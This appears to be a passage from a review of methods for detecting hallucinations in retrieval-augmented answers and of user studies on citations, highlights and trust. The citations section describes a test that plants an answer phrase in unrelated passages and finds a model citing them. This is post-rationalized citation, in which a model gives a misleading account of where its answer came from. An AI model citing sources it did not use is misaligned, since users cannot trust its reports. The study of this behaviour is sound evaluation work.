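Large cloud providers sell this kind of check as a service. Google Cloud's version, described in *Check grounding with RAG*, takes an answer and up to 200 pieces of reference text, and usually responds in less than half a second. It returns an overall support score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of claims that the reference text supports. It also returns citations for each claim and, on request, claim-level scores. It skips sentences that need no source, such as "Here is what I found".

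Google's service counts each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for a sentence that is partly right. In one of its examples, the reference text is about the film *Titanic*, and the answer says that James Cameron directed it and that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54, and the sentence about the cast gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film. A user who saw only the missing citation couldn't tell which name was wrong. The documented output also doesn't distinguish claims that the text contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention.

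AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes how Amazon's service gives two scores for the whole response. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response addresses the question. The relevance score catches errors that the grounding score would miss. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the system answers that London is the capital of the UK, the answer is useless even though the source may well support it.

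The company that uses the service sets a threshold for each score, and the service either blocks responses that score below it or only reports them. AWS's programming reference page *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the fields the service returns: the type of check, the score, the threshold, the action taken and whether the response failed. None of these fields identifies the sentence at fault, so an interface built on them alone could warn users about an answer but couldn't highlight the doubtful part.

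The strictness of the grounding check is also a setting, so the same answer can get different scores. Amazon's default version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while a newer version allows for reasoning. If the application displays the answer as the model writes it, a user may read an irrelevant response before the service marks it.

### Did the model use the passages or its memory?

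Some detectors use measurements from inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time, using a stack of layers with two main parts each. Roughly speaking, attention brings in information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, and a feed-forward network adds information that the model learned in training. If researchers can measure the two contributions separately, they can treat an answer as suspicious when it draws heavily on training and little on the passages.

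ReDeEP, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, introduced two such measures, which Tan and colleagues later adapted to whole sentences:

- **Use of passages.** Find the piece of retrieved text, c, that the model attends to most while writing a sentence, r. The score is cos(e(r), e(c)), the similarity in meaning between the two, where e converts text into a list of numbers.
- **Use of memory.** For each token, compare the model's predictions just before and just after a feed-forward network. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, averaged over the sentence.

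Researchers compute both scores for many parts of the model. Choosing the parts that matter takes a lot of tuning, and the choice may not carry over to another model. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid that choice. To measure use of the passages, they run the model again with random documents in place of the retrieved ones and calculate how far its predictions shift. If the model is just as ready to write "16" after reading a random document, it wasn't relying on the handbook. To measure use of memory, they look at how late in the stack of layers the final choice of word emerges, on the theory that a late choice means the layers were adding more information of their own. For each token, the two measures combine into

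score = λ × (use of memory) − (1 − λ) × (use of passages),

with λ set to 0.5. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

Yeh and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, with four small open models, LUMINA reached 0.74 to 0.86 and ReDeEP 0.73 to 0.81. On a second test set, HalluRAG, with three of those models, LUMINA reached 0.92 to 0.99 and ReDeEP 0.68 to 0.79.

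These are good results, but a much simpler measure sometimes came close. The average uncertainty in the model's word choices scored 0.910 on HalluRAG with Llama 2 7B, where LUMINA scored 0.915. With the 13B version, the gap was much wider (0.78 against 0.92). LUMINA also assumes that the passages are correct and sufficient. Deleting up to 30% of their sentences did little harm with three of the four models, but wrong passages are a more serious problem than incomplete ones.

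Companies that rent a closed model can't see its internal numbers. Tan and colleagues got around this by having Qwen3-0.6B process answers that GPT-4.1 mini had written. For each sentence, they took 476 measurements of how much the small model drew on the retrieved text and on its own memory, then trained a classifier on them. The classifier caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Qwen3-0.6B caught only 31% when asked whether the answers were faithful, so the measurements hold information that is missing from the model's own judgments.

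It is less clear that heavy use of memory is a bad sign. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied citations in long reports by two Llama models and found that the feed-forward networks contributed more strongly to correct citations than to wrong ones. They suggest that the model's memory was confirming what it had read. Their detector measures four things at the moment the model writes the number of a source:

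- how closely the citation matches the source text that the model attends to
- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use for pulling information together
- the size of the feed-forward network's contribution
- whether that contribution points in the same direction as attention's, measured by the cosine between them

On the larger model, the detector reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.737, against 0.536 for ReDeEP's two scores with the same type of classifier. Of the citations it flagged, 33% were wrong (its precision), compared with 19% of all citations (107 of 572). The detector therefore does better than random flagging, but if an interface marked every citation it flagged, about two in three marks would be on correct citations.

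*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how information flowed through Llama 3 8B as it answered multi-step questions, comparing 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three test sets. When the retrieved passages mixed useful and distracting material, the wrong answers tended to depend too much on text that matched the question only superficially, which is nearly the reverse of the memory problem.

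These findings are compatible because the researchers predict different things. Yeh and colleagues predict whether an answer departs from good passages, Dassen and colleagues whether a citation points to the right source, and Guo and colleagues whether an answer is correct when some passages are misleading. Strong use of memory could be a warning sign in the first case but reassuring in the second. Internal measures are therefore reasonable to use in a detector tuned to one task, but users would find a notice such as "this answer relies on the model's memory" hard to interpret.

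### Would the model give the same answer again?

If a model knows something, it should give much the same answer every time, and if it is making something up, the details should vary. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a score for each claim. They had the model answer a question once in its normal way and then 20 more times with a setting that encourages variety. For each claim in the normal answer, a second language model decided whether each of the 20 samples supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The uncertainty is

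u = contradicting samples ÷ (supporting samples + contradicting samples).

If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 are silent, u is 4/16, or 0.25.

Generating twenty extra answers per question would be slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, SpanUQ, to predict u from the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers while it writes the normal answer. SpanUQ adds less than 3% to the time the model takes. Across five models, it picked out claims with u of at least 0.5 with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94.

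Five people checked 2,000 claims against outside sources to find out how u relates to truth. Of the claims with u below 0.2, 5.8% were false, compared with 87.6% of those with u of 0.8 or more. Discarding the 20% of claims that SpanUQ rated most uncertain cut the share of false claims from 18.6% to 10.5%.

This signal can miss a mistake that the model repeats across samples. Of the claims with low uncertainty (u below 0.5), 8.6% were false, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to such repeated errors. Because most claims fall in this group, it held about 147 false claims by their counts, compared with about 226 in the high-uncertainty group. Someone who checked only the claims above 0.5 would have missed roughly four in ten of the false ones.

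Zhang and colleagues tested answers written without retrieval. Retrieval probably makes the problem worse, because every sample is based on the same passages. If the retriever finds last year's handbook, all 20 samples will give 16 weeks and u will be 0. The comparison by Yeh and colleagues is consistent with this. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between sampled answers, scored between 0.45 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, at best little better than guessing. When there is no passage to copy, as with the missing section on parental leave, the samples may well range from 10 to 18 weeks, and the signal should be more useful.

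### From two checks to a suspected stage

The sufficiency judge and the claim detector are the easiest signals to explain to a user, and together they give a rough idea of where an error arose. The table shows the four combinations of their results, each with a sentence an interface could display.

| Are the passages sufficient? | Do they support the claim? | Suspected stage | Sentence for the user |
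|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None, though the document itself may be wrong | "The 2025 handbook states this. Check that this edition is still in force." |
| Yes | No | Generation | "The handbook passage below answers your question, but it doesn't support this statement." |
| No | Yes | Cutting, retrieval or reranking, or a gap in the corpus | "The handbook states this, but the passages found don't fully answer your question." |
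| No | No | The same, followed by generation, since the model should have declined | "The search found no answer to your question, and nothing it found supports this statement." |

In the third combination, the employee asks about parental leave and gets an accurate statement about sick leave. If that answer were rated on support alone, it would get the highest score.

The two checks can't distinguish failures in cutting, retrieval and reranking, because all three leave the generator with too little information. A system could narrow down the cause by also running the sufficiency judge on the longer list of passages that went into the reranker. If that list is sufficient and the final selection isn't, the reranker dropped something the answer needed. RAGEC makes a similar comparison but needs the right answer to do so.

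### Hard cases

**A true claim from memory.** In the GDPR example, the model answers correctly without the definition. Because the passages are insufficient and the claim has no support, the system shows its strongest warning on a correct answer. The sentence in the table is still accurate because it describes the search, not the facts, whereas "This answer is probably wrong" would be inaccurate. Repeated sampling would show little uncertainty here, which hints that the answer is correct, but a mistake learned in training would produce the same result.

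When an answer faithfully copies an outdated passage, every signal is favorable: the passage is relevant, it supports the claim, the model relied on it, and repeated samples agree. The sufficiency judge also passes it, because Joren and colleagues deliberately define sufficiency to allow passages that contain an incorrect answer, since a live system has no way to know. The only useful clue is information about the document. Google Cloud lets a company attach attributes such as an author or a title to each piece of reference text. An edition and a date could similarly be attached to each passage, and the interface could show them next to the claim, as the table does.

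**Conflicting passages.** Suppose the retriever finds both editions, one with 16 weeks and one with 20, and the model answers 16. Joren and colleagues classify contradictory passages as insufficient unless they also contain what a reader needs to choose between them, such as a date. Google's check requires support from only one of the texts, so it could well count the claim as grounded. The result would then be "not sufficient, but supported", which the table would attribute to a search failure, even though the search found both editions and the fault is an old edition that someone should have removed. Conflicts therefore need a separate check that compares the claim with each passage individually and can report that one edition gives 16 weeks and another gives 20. AWS evaluates all the source texts together and returns one score, which can't show the conflict.

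If a search of the handbook returns only the rules on sick leave, and they don't answer the question, the judge correctly rates them insufficient. But the judge receives only the retrieved passages, so its rating can't show whether the handbook lacks the answer or the retriever missed it. Searching again in different words may find a missed page, but a second failure doesn't prove that the handbook lacks the answer.

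With a small corpus, the system could have the judge read everything. Joren and colleagues ran a smaller judge on pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole text as sufficient if any piece was. A handbook of 160,000 tokens would need 100 readings. That is practical for an important question, although a judge that occasionally sees an answer where there is none would have 100 chances to make that mistake. The judge would also miss an answer that needs facts from two distant chapters. In most cases the honest message is that the search found nothing about parental leave, but the handbook may still cover it.

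### What a flag is worth

When a detector highlights a sentence in an answer, the probability that the sentence is faulty depends as much on what proportion of the system's sentences are faulty as on the detector.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, built a very good detector to supply the highlights for an experiment with readers. They had GPT-5 write documents about a fictional company and answers based on them, with deliberate errors in some of the answers. GPT-5 then labeled each of the 605 sentences as supported, contradicting or unsupported. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and identified the type of fault correctly in 102 of them. It also flagged 19 of the 501 sound sentences, so 85% of its 123 flags were correct.

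In that test, 17% of the sentences were faulty. If r is the share of faulty sentences, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of sound sentences that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

Here d is 104/104 = 1 and f is 19/501 = 0.038. The table applies these rates to 1,000 sentences from systems of different quality.

| Faulty sentences | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
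|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (as in the test) | 172 | 31 | 85% |
| 10% | 100 | 34 | 75% |
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 58% |
| 2% | 20 | 37 | 35% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when only 2% of sentences are faulty, it can wrongly flag any of the 980 sound ones in every 1,000, and nearly two flags in three are false. So if a company improves its retrieval and its model, the same detector will seem to get worse. The upper rows are more realistic for current web search products, where Amani and colleagues found 15% to 20% or more of claims unsupported. A system that uses a strong model to answer from a well-kept handbook might be closer to the bottom row.

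A flag's reliability also depends on its type. Of the 19 false flags, 17 were for unsupported claims and two were for contradictions. If 1% of sentences contradicted the source and another 1% were unsupported, a "contradicts the source" flag would be right about 70% of the time and a "not in the source" flag about 22%. The 70% figure is a loose estimate because it depends on just two mistakes, but it makes sense that a contradiction is easier to recognize than a lack of support.

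A detector in real use will probably do worse than this. The same model wrote the material and judged it, and errors that a model inserts on purpose may be easier to spot than those it makes by accident. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5 caught only 66% of the hallucinated answers from GPT-4.1 mini. If it caught 66% of the faulty sentences in the bottom row, with the same rate of false flags, 26% of its flags would be correct, and about seven faulty sentences in every 1,000 would go unflagged.

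These percentages all concern support, but a reader may take a highlight to mean that the sentence is false. If half of the 20 faulty sentences in the bottom row happened to be true, like the remark about two blocks of leave, only 10 of the 57 flagged sentences would be false because of a fault the detector had found, and a reader who took each flag to mean "this is false" would be right about 18% of the time.

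## Do citations help users catch errors?

A reader has to check the source to tell whether a flagged sentence is wrong, and most products supply a citation for that purpose. Opening the citation and reading the passage can expose some errors, but few people do this. In experiments, people trusted answers with links slightly more, even when some of the links were bad.

### What a citation can show

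Suppose the employee reads that she gets 16 weeks of parental leave, followed by a link to page 12 of the handbook. Three separate things may be true of that link:

- The source exists. She can check this by clicking.
- The source supports the claim. She can check this by reading page 12.
- The model used the source, meaning that it took the figure from page 12 and not from its memory. She can't check this, because the answer and the link look the same either way.

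*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls the second property correctness and the third faithfulness. It defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim, and causally influenced it. A citation can therefore be correct without being faithful.

Correct citations can still be useless. In one example, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which the user already knew, but none on "three months", which is what the user asked about.

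A link alone is also a poor sign of quality, because most answers have one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models to cite their sources, and between 84.7% and 98.3% of their answers included at least one web address. Yet in the audit of Google's health overviews described earlier, the cited pages supported only a little over half of the cited statements.

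As with the outdated handbook, a link can have all three properties and still lead to a wrong answer.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems add citations after the model has finished its answer, using a second search to find documents that match the text. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design. Other systems instruct the model to cite the retrieved passages as it writes, which makes faithful citations more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The model may still draw the answer from its training and attach whichever passage contains the right words, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

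They tested for it in Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically for retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of them.
2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
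3. They put this doctored passage in the prompt with the others and asked again.
4. If the model gave the same answer, they recorded whether it now cited the doctored passage too.

The model cited doctored passages on random subjects in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was higher when the researchers doctored one of the original five passages, at 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited and 55% for passages it had cited for another statement.

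Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The model cited up to 57% of the planted passages, which doesn't tell us how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. Genuine sources were usually still in the prompt, so the model may have read the name there and then added an unnecessary citation to the planted passage. The experiment is better evidence that the model cites passages because they contain the right words, an error a user could catch by opening the link and finding text about Nixon.

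The higher rates are also harder to interpret than the 12%. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" hints at the answer. When the model received only the doctored passage, it still produced the original words in 14% to 21% of the cases where it had cited that passage. It may have inferred them from the passage or recalled them from memory.

How the model arrived at its answer matters little to an employee who only wants to know whether she gets 16 weeks, as long as she reads the cited page. If page 12 of the current handbook gives 16 weeks, the answer is right. A colleague could just as reasonably remember the figure and then look up the page to show her.

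Whether the model used the source it cites matters more if the employee doesn't open the link, because she is then relying on the process that produced the answer. A model that generates an answer first and then searches for support may also miss evidence against it. Suppose the retriever finds both editions of the handbook, but the model learned the figure of 16 weeks from an old copy on the web. It could cite last year's edition and ignore this year's, and an employee who opened the link would find that the page supports the answer. This also matters to the company, because correcting the handbook won't reliably correct the answers of a model that isn't using it.

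Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should either omit the citation when it writes from memory or list "model memory" as the source. The user would then know that there was no source to open. But the system would first have to detect when the model was relying on memory, and the internal measures of this are still unreliable.

### Links and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For some participants the cited pages were relevant ones that the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer, and for others they were random pages from other people's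 questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but random citations removed 0.268 points of that gain.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. But by their coefficients, the net gain from random citations is only 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points. They report no test of whether that differs from zero, and with standard errors of about 0.09 on each coefficient, it probably doesn't. The regression also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

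Some of the drop in trust for random citations is likely due to chance differences between the people in the two groups. A random citation number looks just like a relevant one until someone hovers over it, and participants hovered over citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When people did check random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, which isn't low enough to pull down the whole group's average by 0.268.

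Participants who checked the citations reported lower trust in the answer, but they chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking causes distrust. People are more likely to check the source of an answer they already find suspicious, as Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts. Participants also rated each answer only once, so there is no record of how much they trusted it before checking. If seeing a bad source lowered trust, ratings of the next few answers might also fall, but Ding and colleagues found no such drop, even after random citations. Testing whether checking causes distrust would require randomly assigning which answers participants must check.

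A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), gives better evidence about bad links. Li and Aral preregistered the study and recruited 4,927 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers that Google's AI had written to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with their links, and another of 814 saw them without. They measured trust as the average of five ratings on a 7-point scale, such as how accurate and how complete the answer seemed.

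Links raised trust by 0.091 points, about 1.5% of the scale's range, and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects are small. The rise in trust was statistically significant for three of the nine individual questions.

Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.021 points lower for those answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the largest drop within the margin of error, those answers would keep about half of the extra trust that links added. The result is less certain for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because irrelevant links appeared in only two of the answers. For those two, the margin of error is wide enough that an irrelevant link could have cancelled all of the extra trust.

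People given links spent about six seconds longer per answer, with most of the extra time on the first few answers. Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped people notice bad answers.

One of the unaltered answers is more worrying than the altered ones. Google's answer to a question about how governments fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation. One of its links led to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". That title should have raised suspicion, yet this was one of the three questions on which links significantly increased trust. Citations made a faulty answer more convincing here, though this is only one question and other parts of the answer may have been sound.

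Neither experiment measured how many errors people caught, although Kim and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on right and wrong answers that came with both sources and written explanations. In Li and Aral's test, the text of the answer stayed the same when a link went bad, so a participant who ignored the link was at no disadvantage. The two experiments show that people give an answer some credit for links they haven't examined, but not how well people judge an answer once they have read the source.

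### How often people open the sources

In ordinary use, people rarely open the cited sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked a source cited in it in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

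The 1% figure is probably a slight underestimate. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources, and they collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also aren't worth checking, and someone who looks up an actor's age may reasonably stop at the overview. Still, accounting for these factors is unlikely to raise the figure enough to make citations an effective safeguard.

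People check references only a little more when their task is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots with in-text references. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but their hover rate was only about 22% and their click rate about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference. The hover and click rates are rough because the study had only 12 students, all from one university.

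Suppose 100 answers each contain an error that the cited page would expose. If users open the sources of 12% of answers, regardless of quality, they will miss at least 88 of the errors. They would catch more if they mainly checked answers they doubted. Ding and colleagues found that checking is associated with low trust, which suggests that users do this. But it helps only if the answers that look doubtful are the wrong ones, and an invented figure in a fluent sentence may not arouse suspicion.

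### What should a citation point to?

Checking an answer is easier if an employee doesn't have to search a whole handbook for one number. A citation can point to the whole document, the passage the system retrieved, or just the few sentences that support the claim. Some designs combine these. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) saw a pop-up with excerpts from the cited page and its address.

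Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, compared two versions of a writing tool whose answers quoted research documents. Twenty-six professional storytellers used each version for 20 minutes. In the plain version, a numbered badge opened the whole document, and 11 of the 26 opened at least one document. In the other version, they could also click a quote to jump to its exact place in the document, and 17 opened at least one.

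The average number of documents opened per person rose from 1.77 to 2.58, which could be chance (p = 0.256). Visits of under 30 seconds rose more clearly, from 0.35 to 1.31 (p = 0.04), as would be expected if people found the right place faster. However, the second version also colored each quote by how well it matched the source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the direct links from that of the colors.

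Another advantage of verbatim quotes is that a simple program can check whether they appear in the source. Xu and colleagues ran such a program on 1,340 quotes and found 84 that matched poorly. They read those 84 and found that the model had invented 37 and attributed another 36 to the wrong source.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that looks for a minimal set of sentences from which the same model gives the same answer as it gave from the full text. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP first discards large blocks of text that the answer doesn't need, then removes single sentences from what is left.

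The selected text is about 3% to 11% of the original across five sets of questions. Finding it takes 4 to 10 seconds and costs 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. Simpler methods often select text that isn't enough to reproduce the answer. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick out the supporting sentences, its selection was enough in 65% to 79% of cases. The 5% of the text most similar to the question was enough in only 24% to 46%.

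Eight people then rated how useful the text was for judging answers about four documents, compared with retrieved passages of up to 500 tokens.

| Document | Usefulness of BLIP's text (1 to 5) | Usefulness of retrieved passages | BLIP's text was the right amount | Retrieved passages were the right amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | 4.1 | 3.1 | 75% | 38% |
| Legal document | 5.0 | 3.1 | 100% | 25% |
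| Scientific paper | 4.9 | 3.3 | 88% | 20% |
| Financial document | 5.0 | 2.8 | 63% | 0% |

One participant complained that a retrieved passage "looks more like a search result than provenance", and wanted to see why the system had given its answer. The description is fair, since a retriever selects text that resembles the question. When participants had no supporting text, they resorted to keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches on average.

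The study is small, and it measured how useful the text seemed, not whether people judged the answers correctly. This matters because a model can reproduce an answer from text that doesn't support it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is when a scientific paper came out, and one of the minimal texts is an entry in that paper's bibliography for a different paper from the same year. The model gives the same year from either text, and only a human reader can tell that the entry doesn't support the answer. A model that remembers the answer could presumably also reproduce it from barely related text.

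Minimal text is also risky when the answer is wrong. The research associate in the earlier example got a wrong answer because the model overlooked a remark that the 10 weeks for temporary staff didn't apply to her. Removing that remark wouldn't change the model's answer, so a method like BLIP would cut it, even though it was the only sentence that could have shown her the mistake.

The participants had a milder version of this problem. One minimal text called a police officer the "reporting officer" without making clear whether he had used force, so they needed more context to decide. Lin and colleagues propose letting users expand or shorten the text themselves. Highlighting the minimal text inside the full passage would be safer for the research associate, because the exception would stay on the screen next to the 10 weeks.

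## Do highlights and confidence scores help, and what if they are wrong?

Readers open few sources, so a mark on the answer itself may do more good than another link, if it directs them to the one or two statements that most need checking. A company with a detector has several choices about how to show its results:

- A mark can cover a word, a phrase, a sentence or the whole answer.
- The interface can mark only the doubtful parts, only the well-supported parts, or everything on a scale.
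- It can use color, a number such as "85% confident", or wording such as "I can't confirm this".
- It can leave a doubtful claim in place and mark it, or it can rewrite or remove the claim.

Experiments have tested most of these options. Some recorded what people thought of the marks and others what people did, and the two kinds of result often disagree.

### What readers prefer

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of the answer was wrong, and the correct Wikipedia paragraph appeared beside it. Participants rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions. Two versions colored every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, two highlighted only the parts with a factuality score below 0.5, and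 two printed the scores as numbers. In each pair, one version scored single words and the other scored phrases.

All six versions raised trust, from 2.63 for the plain answer to between 3.21 and 3.62 on a 7-point scale. Participants found it easier to judge accuracy when every part had a color, or when only the doubtful words did. Printed numbers made no significant difference to how easy this was. About 53% preferred marks on phrases and 27% on words, and the favorite design colored every phrase. That preference is a weak basis for choosing a design, since the six versions didn't differ significantly from one another in trust or ease.

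Trust in the system rose when the marks showed that half the answer was wrong. A system that points out its own mistakes may deserve more trust. Trust rose among the 87 people who had already doubted the plain answer and fell among the 17 who had thought it accurate. Do and colleagues interpret this as calibration, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to move toward the average when asked again.

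Participants in this experiment did not have to find any errors. The marks were also always right, because the researchers made them by hand. A 2025 successor, *Highlight All the Phrases*, also found that highlights raised trust and made answers easier to check, according to the summary in *When Should I Trust This?*.

Most of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred confidence scores given as percentages to "high" or "low" because percentages seemed more exact. But they understood the percentages differently. Some took them as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that".

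### Do marks help readers catch errors?

The most encouraging result comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). In its shopping task, 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3 to pick, from pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space relative to its length. For some participants, the tool colored each measurement by the probability the model had assigned to the number when generating it, with red for 50% or less and green for anything higher.

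People in every group were highly accurate on two routine comparisons. On a third, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement, which was marked in red for those who saw colors. Among people without colors, 26% made the right choice, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green.

The red marks helped by prompting people to search again. Among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colors asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't. Average ratings of the tool's reliability didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

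The experiment favored the colors in two ways. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third comparison, so red usually did mark an error, and asking again usually produced the right figure. An employee who repeats a question to a handbook system, however, may get the same wrong passage again. Even in the experiment's favorable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw the colors chose the wrong car. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similarly difficult comparison right.

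Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, found no such benefit from highlighting doubtful text. They had 148 employees of their company read short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five versions.

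| Version | Example | Right judgments | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | The same sentence, with the doubtful part in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Sound parts highlighted | The same sentence, with the sound part in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | He studied architecture [..] | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
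| Doubtful parts made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People made significantly fewer correct judgments when doubtful parts were highlighted than when those parts were removed or made vague. The difference between highlighting and the plain version could be due to chance. Still, 66% accuracy with highlighting is surprisingly low. Human annotators made the highlights and the researchers treated them as perfect, so anyone who took orange text as false and the rest as true should have scored close to 100%.

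One possible reason is that fewer people opened Wikipedia when they saw orange highlights, although that difference could also be chance. The highlights apparently didn't lead people to check, as they had in the shopping task. If that explains why the two experiments conflict, a highlight's usefulness depends on the check it prompts, and an interface should make the source passage easy to reach from the highlight.

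Removal scored well partly because of how the test was designed. When Do and Geyer removed a false claim and later asked about it, participants could reject it because it was missing from the answer. The test never removed true claims, but a real detector would remove some, and participants would probably have rejected those too.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 participants a language model's advice on numerical estimates and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants had no source to open. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had the uncertain words highlighted, and some implied an answer that the reader had to work out. According to *When Should I Trust This?*, highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. One would expect this from a mark that makes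 people suspicious but gives them no way to check the answer.

A general disclaimer can't flag the wrong sentence, since it applies to the whole answer. But Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students took diagnostic advice.

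### Long answers

In a long answer, readers also need to know which marks to deal with first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular chatbot users to review long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate. Participants could check five items in each text. The simpler interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, while U-Lens showed a ranked list of doubtful items. An item could be a word, a sentence, a longer passage or a questionable connection between two statements, and a card explained the concern and suggested how to check it.

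| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in verdicts was not. U-Lens therefore helped people find errors to check more than it helped them decide what was true. Both interfaces used the same scoring model for words and sentences, so better detection of single faulty claims doesn't explain the gain. The ranking, the smaller marks and the explanations all differed between the interfaces, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also didn't measure how many errors were left in the text after the five checks, which is what the teammate would care about.

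### Marking support instead of doubt

A highlight can also show where a statement came from. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeats the user's question with the key facts tagged, then writes an answer with the matching phrases tagged. The interface gives each fact and its matching phrases the same color, so a reader can quickly see which fact each step uses.

The researchers tested these highlights on 63 students, who judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Half the answers in the pool were right. Each student judged ten answers, either with highlights or as plain text, and had at most two minutes for each.

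| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 28% |

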